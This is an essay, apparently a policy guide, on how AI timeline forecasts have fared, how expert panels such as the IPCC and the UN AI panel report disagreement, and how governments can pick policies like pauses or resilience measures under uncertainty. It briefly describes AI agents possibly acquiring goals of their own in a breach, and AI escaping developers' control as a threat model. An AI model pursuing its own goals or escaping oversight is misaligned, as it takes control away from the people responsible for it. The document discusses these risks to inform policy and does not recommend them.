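The authors got 65% by averaging the predictions within categories first, but averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%. The time horizon is particularly hard to score because progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published, which contained an error. By August they estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than many forecasts that had sounded more moderate.

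In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives as an important reason that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before full automation. In 2026 the group's dates moved earlier again. The table shows two members' median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

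| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. By August the group had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and both gave similar dates. But there was still a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

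In November the group changed its forecasts again, making 2027 the likely year for superhuman AI researchers, after METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%.

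A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to doubt the model, but also a reason to check the result. Suppose METR would be six times as likely to publish such an estimate if the acceleration were real than if it were not (the figure is invented). Someone who trusted the model completely would then raise their probability that the acceleration was real from 4% to only 20%. To raise it much further, they would also have to conclude that the model was wrong. The group looked for faults in its model but reached no firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

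METR's estimate is uncertain. It measured recent benchmark progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced that to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. METR also said much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the lower figure is right, the group's decision in December 2025 to expect less acceleration from AI may have been better than it now looks.

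The group moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so repeated moves in one direction can be a sign of reacting too slowly to new evidence. But three in a row is weak evidence of this, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

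### Revenue, adoption and growth

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost everyone expected. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn an annualised $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In September, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027* forecast for the leading company. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high, which would be a rare overestimate of revenue.

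Adoption also ran a little ahead of forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Still, about three-quarters of American businesses don't use AI, and many that do may use it for only a few tasks.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. This forecast took little skill, because simply assuming no change would have given the same answer. Most of the forecasts that would separate optimistic economists from pessimistic ones, such as the 3.5% growth economists expect if AI progress is rapid, concern later years and can't be scored yet.

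AI may already be having smaller effects that don't show in national figures. In late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about recent entrants to the workforce, they made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists attributed the fall to AI and others to the wider economy.

Revenue can grow fast while GDP growth stays ordinary. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is about a third of 1% of it, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Two more years at that rate would turn $100 billion into $2.3 trillion, nearly 8% of today's American economy. Such growth may not continue, but GDP figures can't yet provide much evidence for or against transformation by 2035.

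People who forecast AI capabilities well may be no better than others at forecasting the effects of those capabilities. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) gives the example of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, finding that its technical predictions mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. AI Digest's forecasters similarly overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

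### How large a correction to make

The record justifies moving some forecasts earlier, but the size of the correction depends on which past error a committee uses. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert thought that AGI, if it comes this century, would arrive by 2050, about 24 years away. Here are three ways to correct that date:

| Past forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Corrected date for AGI |
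|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's median for FrontierMath in 2025 | About 1 year | About 1 year | 2050 |
| Todd's forecast that AI would nearly solve FrontierMath | About 5½ years | About 1 year | About 2031 |
| AI researchers' median for a major mathematics problem | About 30 years | Less than 2 years | Late 2027 |

An adviser can choose whichever row gives the date they want, since the third gives 2027 and the first changes nothing. The three forecasts also came from different people, so none directly measures how LEAP's experts err about AGI. A committee should calculate the correction from every comparable forecast by the same group, including those that predicted faster progress than occurred. For the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, that would mean a later date.

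The underestimates also amount to fewer separate mistakes than they seem to, because FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problem are all mathematics. Models that reason for longer before answering improved at mathematics and programming together. Companies can train AI more easily on such subjects because a computer can check many of the answers. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people in the industry hoped in 2025 that this training would also help AI with messier work, but for a while it mostly didn't. A committee that corrects its forecasts for hospitals or law courts by the full size of the errors in mathematics is assuming that progress in mathematics will carry over to those settings.

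Forecasters chose many of these questions because they were easy to score, but tasks that are easy to score are also easier for AI companies to improve on. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. Some AI companies also work specifically on raising their SWE-bench scores. Surprisingly high benchmark scores may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

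Revenue is the best evidence against dismissing the forecasting record on the grounds that benchmark scores may not reflect usefulness. Customers generally pay for a product because they expect to use it, and forecasters underestimated revenue more than they underestimated most of the 2025 benchmarks. But revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce, and some may be paying for experiments they will later drop.

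Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's practical effects, since forecasters probably did worse on these partly because they had fewer past figures to extrapolate. A health ministry, for example, could start recording how many hours staff spend on paperwork in hospitals with and without AI. By 2028 its advisers would have a trend to extrapolate, and the results would matter more to the ministry's budget than another AI score in mathematics.

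## Reporting disagreement to decision-makers

A committee that has corrected its forecasts still has to report them, and a minister may read only one page. In the earlier nine-person example, the advisers finished with estimates from 5% to 80% for the chance that AI will pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI by the end of 2035. The median was 30% and the average 35%. The committee could report this in five ways, and each hides something:

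| Form | The finding | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed text | "AI could pass the test by 2035, but we think it more likely to take longer." | How likely, and how much members differ |
| A range | "Members put the chance at between 5% and 80%." | Seven of the nine are between 20% and 50% |
| A full distribution | "Members' estimates are 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 80%." | Why they differ |
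| Rival scenarios | "If AI's success in software carries over to other office work, it could pass by the early 2030s. If not, it may still fall short in 2045." | How likely each scenario is |
| A signed minority view | "Eight of us put the chance at 50% or less. Member I puts it at 80%, because newer models finish long projects that older ones could not." | The eight range from 5% to 50% |

The agreed text hides the most disagreement, because nine members who all said 10% could have signed it too. The range appears to reveal more, but it depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, and readers may mistake the spread of opinions for the committee's uncertainty about one number.

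A full distribution is the most informative form for anyone with time to study it, unless the committee pools it into a single figure. If half of a panel gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and the other half gives it no chance, the average is 35%, the same as if every member had said 35%. The divided panel has a dispute that new evidence might settle, and the minister should hear about it.

Readers of two scenarios may assume that they are equally likely, so the committee should give each a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that success in software will carry over, and that AI would have an 80% chance of passing the test if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5%, or 35%, and the minister can see that most of it depends on whether success in software carries over.

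### The dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate

The US intelligence agencies included several signed minority views in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. These had little effect, though such views seem the best protection against false unanimity. The agencies wrote the classified estimate in about three weeks, before Congress voted on war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

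Some of the dissents were easy to find. In a box at the end of the summary, the State Department's intelligence bureau said the evidence did not make a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium, though it agreed the nuclear programme had restarted. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

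Another dissent was much harder to find. The State Department's bureau called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this assessment ended up, apparently by mistake, in a box about the tubes, some 60 pages from the main discussion of uranium. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary.

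The unclassified version released to the public changed "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes to "Iraq has continued". It said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, without revealing that the Energy Department's specialists were among them, and it left out the Air Force's dissent.

After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. It also criticised the public version for dropping caveats. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that the daily intelligence briefings for senior officials had been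 even more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate.

The dissenters were right about the tubes and the drones, but the phrase "most agencies" encouraged readers to count votes instead of comparing expertise. If an AI committee splits eight to one on whether hospitals will adopt a system, and the dissenter is the only member who has run a hospital, the committee's report should say so.

The dissents also could not reveal a mistake that everyone shared. No agency rejected the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question directly. A committee should therefore report the quality of its shared evidence as well as its disagreements. If all nine advisers rely on the same METR estimate, the minister needs to know this even if nobody disputes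 the estimate.

### Climate reports and the missing ice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, relies mainly on agreed text and ranges. IPCC authors discuss a finding until they agree, without voting. If they can't agree, they may describe alternative interpretations. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, by the Stanford AI researcher Bommasani (2025), makes a proposal modeled on this procedure.

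Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rate confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on the quality and amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Where the evidence also supports a probability, the reports use fixed terms. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. AI forecasters could usefully report confidence and probability separately too. A 30% chance based on a long record of similar events deserves more confidence than one based on nine people's judgement.

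The IPCC's fixed terms are less worth copying. On its scale, the nine advisers' mean of 35% is "about as likely as not", but their median of 30% is "unlikely", so a secretary could change the tone of the report by choosing one over the other. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues also found in 2009 that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and understood them better when the number appeared beside the word.

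A more serious criticism came from Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007. That year the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists could not agree on how to model it. The IPCC noted the omission in its summary and said it could not rule out larger rises, but people naturally repeated the range without the caveat.

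Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the search for agreement had favoured what models could calculate and played down what nobody understood well. They argued that policymakers also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities, and suggested giving more weight to evidence other than models, such as observations, records of past climates and experts' own probability estimates.

The IPCC changed its practice in 2013, when it included an estimate for faster ice flow in its projections. In 2021 it projected a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It stated separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, though it had low confidence in that figure. A planner choosing the height of a sea wall can use both numbers. Other bodies can also report a poorly understood danger this way, without pretending to agree on its probability.

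Bommasani, who favours consensus, accepts this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. In an AI forecast, the counterpart to the missing ice might be AI's effect on its own development. If a panel leaves this effect out because it can't agree on how to model it, the published date rests on an unstated assumption that the effect is zero. Leaving out possible delays, such as a war that stops chip production, has the same result.

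### How the AI bodies report disagreement

The two main international reports on AI follow different rules from the IPCC and from each other:

| Body | Who decides the wording | Where disagreement appears | How it expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Governments line by line, with a veto for scientists | Alternative interpretations in the text | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood |
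| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | The panel's 40 members | A general disclaimer, and conflicting studies in the text | Ordinary words, some ranges and a list of evidence gaps |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, after advice | The text, with footnotes or an appendix for advisers who still differ | Mostly ordinary words, with alternative paths for AI progress |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel says that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. It also calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". No member signed a dissent, and the panel doesn't say which points members disputed or how many had to agree to include a finding.

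Tucker and colleagues complain that this smooths over disagreement, which they expect among 40 experts and think should be visible. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its rules for minority positions and its confidence in each finding. This is fair, although they misquote the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, which would be a much more damaging admission. The panel had only about three months between its first meeting and the report, so it may yet adopt such rules.

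The panel is better at reporting disagreement between studies. It reports both a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide growth.

Its treatment of the future is weaker. The panel describes "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" paths for AI without dates or probabilities, and writes that the field is advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems. All the members could accept that sentence even if some expect such systems in 2028 and others in 2080, if at all, and nobody will be able to score it as a forecast.

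The panel's economic forecasts use different measures and assumptions, so a minister can't treat them as one range. They include an effect on productivity of less than 1% over ten years, a 5–7% increase in GDP, and a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation. The panel also describes a survey median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity, but according to its own footnote, that figure is total productivity growth, including growth unrelated to AI.

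The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faces less scientific scrutiny for its shorter thematic briefs than for its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It released the first brief, about the breach of Hugging Face, in September as an "advance unedited version". In the press release, the panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen later, and gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training can give AI agents goals of their own. The panel doesn't say how many members favour each reading, and the release also contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much easier to quote than the caveats.

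Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight. The press release does mention the overlooked precautions, so the dispute is largely about emphasis. If any of the 40 members shared the objection, governments would have learned more from a paragraph signed by those members than from the blended text.

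The International AI Safety Report has clearer rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair has the final say on wording, and the writers should report where and why experts disagree. An advisory panel made up mostly of government nominees comments on drafts, and advisers who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. These rules covered only the first report, but a notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 while a second edition was in preparation, still stated that the report could note dissenting views.

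That is the closest either body comes to a signed minority view, but the rules allow it for the advisers, not for the experts who write the text. Readers also can't assume that the writers agree. The interim version, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

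The International AI Safety Report has reported disagreement more openly. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report noted that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. This is much better than an average, but "some" could mean two experts or two hundred. The 2026 edition described it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but it gave no probabilities, so each reader can choose the path that suits them.

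Even if a report words its disagreements carefully, officials may leave them out when they present it. When the UN panel's report came out, Guterres said "its message is clear" and urged leaders to act "without delay", Xinhua reported. Neither the UN nor any government had to approve the findings, so he could describe them as he liked. The panel could make its main disagreement harder to overlook by stating it in the first paragraph of the summary.

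### What experts can agree on

A report full of disagreements may give governments nothing to act on. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and argues that AI policy badly needs more of it. Negotiators have treated the IPCC's approved summaries as settled, so they could debate policy rather than the facts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly called a shared, science-based picture an important first step towards collective action.

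The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) goes further and calls technical consensus necessary for any global commitment. That is too strong. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, while scientists were still establishing the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

Bommasani's best reply to the complaint that AI researchers disagree too much is that people who dispute forecasts can agree on how to measure things. His examples include establishing which tests of AI models are valid and what they cost, and deciding which models a law should cover. Some researchers support a legal threshold based on the computing power used in training, some consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and some would combine it with other measures. They could still agree on what each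 measure captures and how reliably anyone can check it.

Researchers have already reached agreements of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) sets out which safety problems scientists should work on first, and people can accept those priorities without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Researchers also broadly agree that the risk from releasing a model openly should be judged by how much danger the release adds to what already exists, though they disagree about how much it adds.

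Agreement on how to measure AI progress doesn't settle whether a minister should plan for AGI by 2035, and the choice of test can depend on an unstated forecast. Someone who expects AI's software skills to carry over to other work will accept a coding test as a measure of general progress, while someone who doesn't will also want tests in hospitals and law courts. A committee should therefore write agreed text only for claims it has evidence for, such as how AI performed on a named test, and report its members' forecasts separately, including where they disagree.

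### False balance and manufactured doubt

The strongest objection to publishing dissent is that it rewards people who are paid to create doubt. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". An apparent dispute among scientists was enough to delay regulation, even without proof that cigarettes were safe. Some fossil fuel companies later used much the same tactic. A 1995 draft paper for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, included a section conceding that contrarian theories offered no convincing argument against the standard explanation of global warming. The coalition dropped the section and continued to question the science in public.

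Honest reporters can make the problem worse by giving both sides equal space. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it, though scientists overwhelmingly held the first.

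A signed minority view could make it harder for a minister to tell whether experts agree or are divided, even if the vote appears beside it. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel held each view. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side had more trouble telling the issues on which experts agreed from those on which they were divided.

The comparison with tobacco and climate has limits, though. In those cases, companies attacked strong evidence that smoking causes cancer and that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Nobody has comparable evidence about when AGI will arrive. Companies also have incentives on both sides, since one raising money gains if officials believe that AGI is close, and one trying to avoid regulation gains if they believe that AI is an ordinary product. A committee that excludes dissent to keep out manufactured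 doubt may therefore end up shielding overconfident claims that other interested parties promote.

It can instead ask three things of anyone who wants space for a dissent:

- **Stated reasons.** The dissenter gives evidence or an argument that other members can check. "AI is overhyped" and "the experts always underestimate AI" don't qualify without a record to support them.
- **Disclosed interests.** The dissenter names employers, funders and investments that the answer could affect. An interest doesn't disqualify anyone, but readers should see it. The UN panel's members must disclose theirs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but readers of its July report couldn't see the declarations.
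- **A forecast that can fail.** The dissenter gives a probability and a date, or at least names a result that would change their mind.

The last test is probably hardest for a professional doubter, who can ask for more research for decades without ever being wrong. But it needs some flexibility. In 2002 the State Department's bureau refused to predict when Iraq might get a nuclear weapon, because it saw no coherent programme from which to project a date. Requiring a date would have excluded the best dissent in the estimate. But the bureau also wrote that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, which inspectors could check. A skeptic who won't forecast AGI can likewise predict what share of hospitals will use an AI system in 2028.

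Members should apply the same tests to the majority's view, so that the minority doesn't face a higher standard. Someone outside the majority, such as the auditor, should decide whether a dissent passes. An engineer who can't reveal an employer's results could show them to the auditor in confidence. A well-funded lobby could satisfy all three tests, so a dissent that passes should get only a short paragraph and a place in the scoring record. If the dissent's forecast fails, the dissenter should explain why before getting space for the same argument again.

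The nine advisers could then combine several of the forms. In this invented version, both dissenters have passed the tests and agreed to sign, and their interests appear in a note below:

"We agree that AI agents can complete much longer software tasks than they could two years ago, but we disagree about how far this will carry over to other office work, and we have little evidence on that question. Our median estimate is a 30% chance that AI will pass the AGI test by the end of 2035, and we have low confidence in it. Our nine estimates are 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 80%. Member I (80%) expects agents to complete 160-hour software tasks reliably by the end of 2027, and would lower their estimate to 50% if that doesn't happen. Member A (5%) expects agents to fail at this because long projects depend on unwritten knowledge, and would raise their estimate to 25% if agents succeed."

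## Choosing policy while forecasts still differ

Advisers whose estimates of the chance of some AI development range from 15% to 60% may still agree on what the government should do about it. Whether they agree depends on how much worse it would be to act too late than to act unnecessarily.

### The probability at which to act

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against an event that has probability p. If it acts and the event doesn't happen, it has wasted C. If it doesn't act and the event happens, it is worse off by L than if it had acted. In the other two cases it chose correctly. The expected cost of a mistake is therefore (1 − p)C if it acts and pL if it doesn't, so it should act when

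(1 − p)C < pL, or p > C/(C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%, so everyone on a panel whose forecasts range from 15% to 60% should support the precaution. If L is only 2, the threshold is about 33% and the panel splits.

L is easy to overestimate because it includes only the damage the precaution would prevent, minus the precaution's cost. Suppose the event would do 100 units of damage and the precaution costs 1 unit. L is 9 if the precaution would prevent 10% of the damage, but only 2 if it would prevent 3%. How well a measure would work can therefore matter as much as how dangerous AI is.

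A committee can often decide without exact values for L and C. Someone who gives the event probability p should support the precaution if L/C exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 5.7 for the member at 15% and 0.67 for the member at 60%. The whole panel should therefore favour action if acting too late is at least six times as bad as acting needlessly, and oppose it if acting too late is less than two-thirds as bad. The disagreement about the forecast affects the decision only between those ratios.

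### When the costs are in dispute

People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about C and L. Suppose two advisers both give an event a 30% chance. One puts C at 1 and L at 9 and supports a new rule. The other expects the rule to drive research abroad and puts C at 4 and L at 6, which raises the threshold to 40%. Another hearing on AI timelines probably won't settle their dispute.

In a public argument in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hodak could accept Hendrycks's forecast and still make that objection. A committee could examine the objection by asking what inspectors would need to see and whether audits of a few large data centres would be enough.

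Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who believed superintelligence was three years away could justify nearly anything, including nationalising AI companies and excluding foreign researchers. The paper's claim that language models can't reason has held up poorly, but the warning doesn't depend on it.

Members may also choose values of C and L that suit the policy they already want. The secretary can reduce this by collecting each member's private estimates of both along with the forecasts. Experts can estimate how many jobs or lives are at stake, but ministers have to decide how to weigh jobs against lives.

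The formula is a poor guide when L is enormous. If L is a million times C, a probability of one in a million justifies action, and nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. The precaution could also cause a disaster, for example by letting a hostile state take the lead, and C must include that possibility.

### The evidence dilemma

A government can also wait for better evidence, but the UN's scientific panel warned that it may arrive too late to use. Let q be the chance that the evidence arrives too late if the event is coming. The expected cost of waiting is then pqL. With p at 30%, C at 1 and L at 9, the expected cost is 0.7 for acting now and 2.7q for waiting. Waiting is better if q is below about 26%, assuming that the evidence will be conclusive and that waiting has no other costs.

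Faster AI progress raises q. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why the International AI Safety Report started publishing updates between editions. Some campaigners have given up on policy altogether. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call this defeatist and premature, and note that California had just put forward proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

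A government that acts early may write rules for the wrong technology. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. The threshold was a reasonable proxy for capability when lawmakers chose it, but companies then learned to get more from each operation. A law can allow for this by letting a regulator revise the threshold within limits that lawmakers set.

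### The case for building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity but to change the economy over decades, with people still in control. They argue that controls designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

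*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because its core methods are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict openly released models, then public access to the companies' own models, and perhaps research. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train a model, those controls could fail all at once.

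Narayanan and Kapoor would instead find and fix weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and track dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson similarly argues that resilience is valuable whether the future with AI is good or bad. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the US government earlier tried to restrict encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

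Their case for resilience is strongest when the threat is people misusing AI. It is weaker when the threat is AI that escapes its developers' control, where they rely more on their forecast that people will stay in charge. Resilience also takes time to build, and a five-year programme to secure hospitals won't be ready if the danger arrives in two. They admit that governments have neglected resilience so far because many separate bodies would have to cooperate.

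### The case for slowing down

The AI Futures Project starts from the opposite forecast. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that superhuman AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

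They argue that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend. If a company used a flawed system to design its successors, progress could speed up when people most needed time to find the flaw. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need a deal. If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

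Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, disagrees about the remedy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose great benefits. Amodei prefers a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

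Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day period starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger measure, in which auditors check how companies use their computing power and a cap limits the share they spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap would gain about a year, which they think is most likely not enough unless a lasting agreement follows.

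These estimates are rough, and Lifland's come from a forecasting model whose prediction had recently differed from METR's estimate. The case for a pause also depends heavily on whether other countries would join. If they didn't, L would be smaller because the pause would prevent less damage, but the country that paused would still bear the cost. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, however, resilience alone would leave very little time to correct a mistake.

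### Measures that suit both forecasts

These two camps agree on several policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. They all wanted outside audits of advanced models, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that its spread through the economy was generally good.

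They also shared a forecast, which has held up less well. None of them expected AI to be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, yet by September 2026 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. This doesn't weaken the case for audits or whistleblower protection.

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute also looked for measures of this kind at a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation's report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), describes strong support for "no-regrets" actions, which are useful without a confident forecast. The options include independent government testing of models, exercises for AI emergencies, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and an office to coordinate the response. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns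 for limits on advanced AI, funded the work, and participants did not individually endorse the list. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement with their opponents is therefore better evidence that such measures suit both forecasts.

In the formula, a no-regrets measure has a C of zero or less, because its everyday benefits at least equal its cost. Few measures meet this standard. IFP, a Washington think tank, uses a looser one and looks for measures with low costs or clear benefits even if the main risk proves unlikely. One of its 23 recommendations is to give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. Another is to tighten controls on chip exports, which someone who puts cooperation with China first might consider very harmful.

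The committee can sort its options by asking what each would do under fast and slow progress:

| Measure | If AI progress is fast | If AI progress is slow | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing, incident reporting and emergency exercises | Officials get earlier warning and have practised | They handle today's failures better | Now |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Fewer AI attacks succeed | Fewer ordinary attacks succeed | Now |
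| A waiting period for new models | People have more time to check each model | Useful models improve more slowly | Pass the law now, apply it at a trigger |
| A cap on computing power for improving AI | Progress slows, perhaps by a year | Research slows for little benefit | At a trigger |
| An international ban on training more capable models | It may prevent a disaster if others comply | Countries lose years of benefits and keep an inspection system they don't need | Only with strong evidence and a way to end it |
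| Open release of a highly capable model | Nobody can recall a dangerous capability | More people can use and study AI | Only after thorough testing |
| Replacing most of a tax office's staff with AI | It may save money, but few people can take over if the AI fails | The office loses skills it still needs | After a trial that keeps the staff |

The last three are hard to reverse, and a government might allow or do two of them out of enthusiasm for AI. C is higher when a measure is hard to end. Suppose a needless measure costs 1 a year and L is 18. If the government can end it after two years, C is 2 and the threshold is 10%. If it lasts 20 years, C is 20 and the threshold is about 53%.

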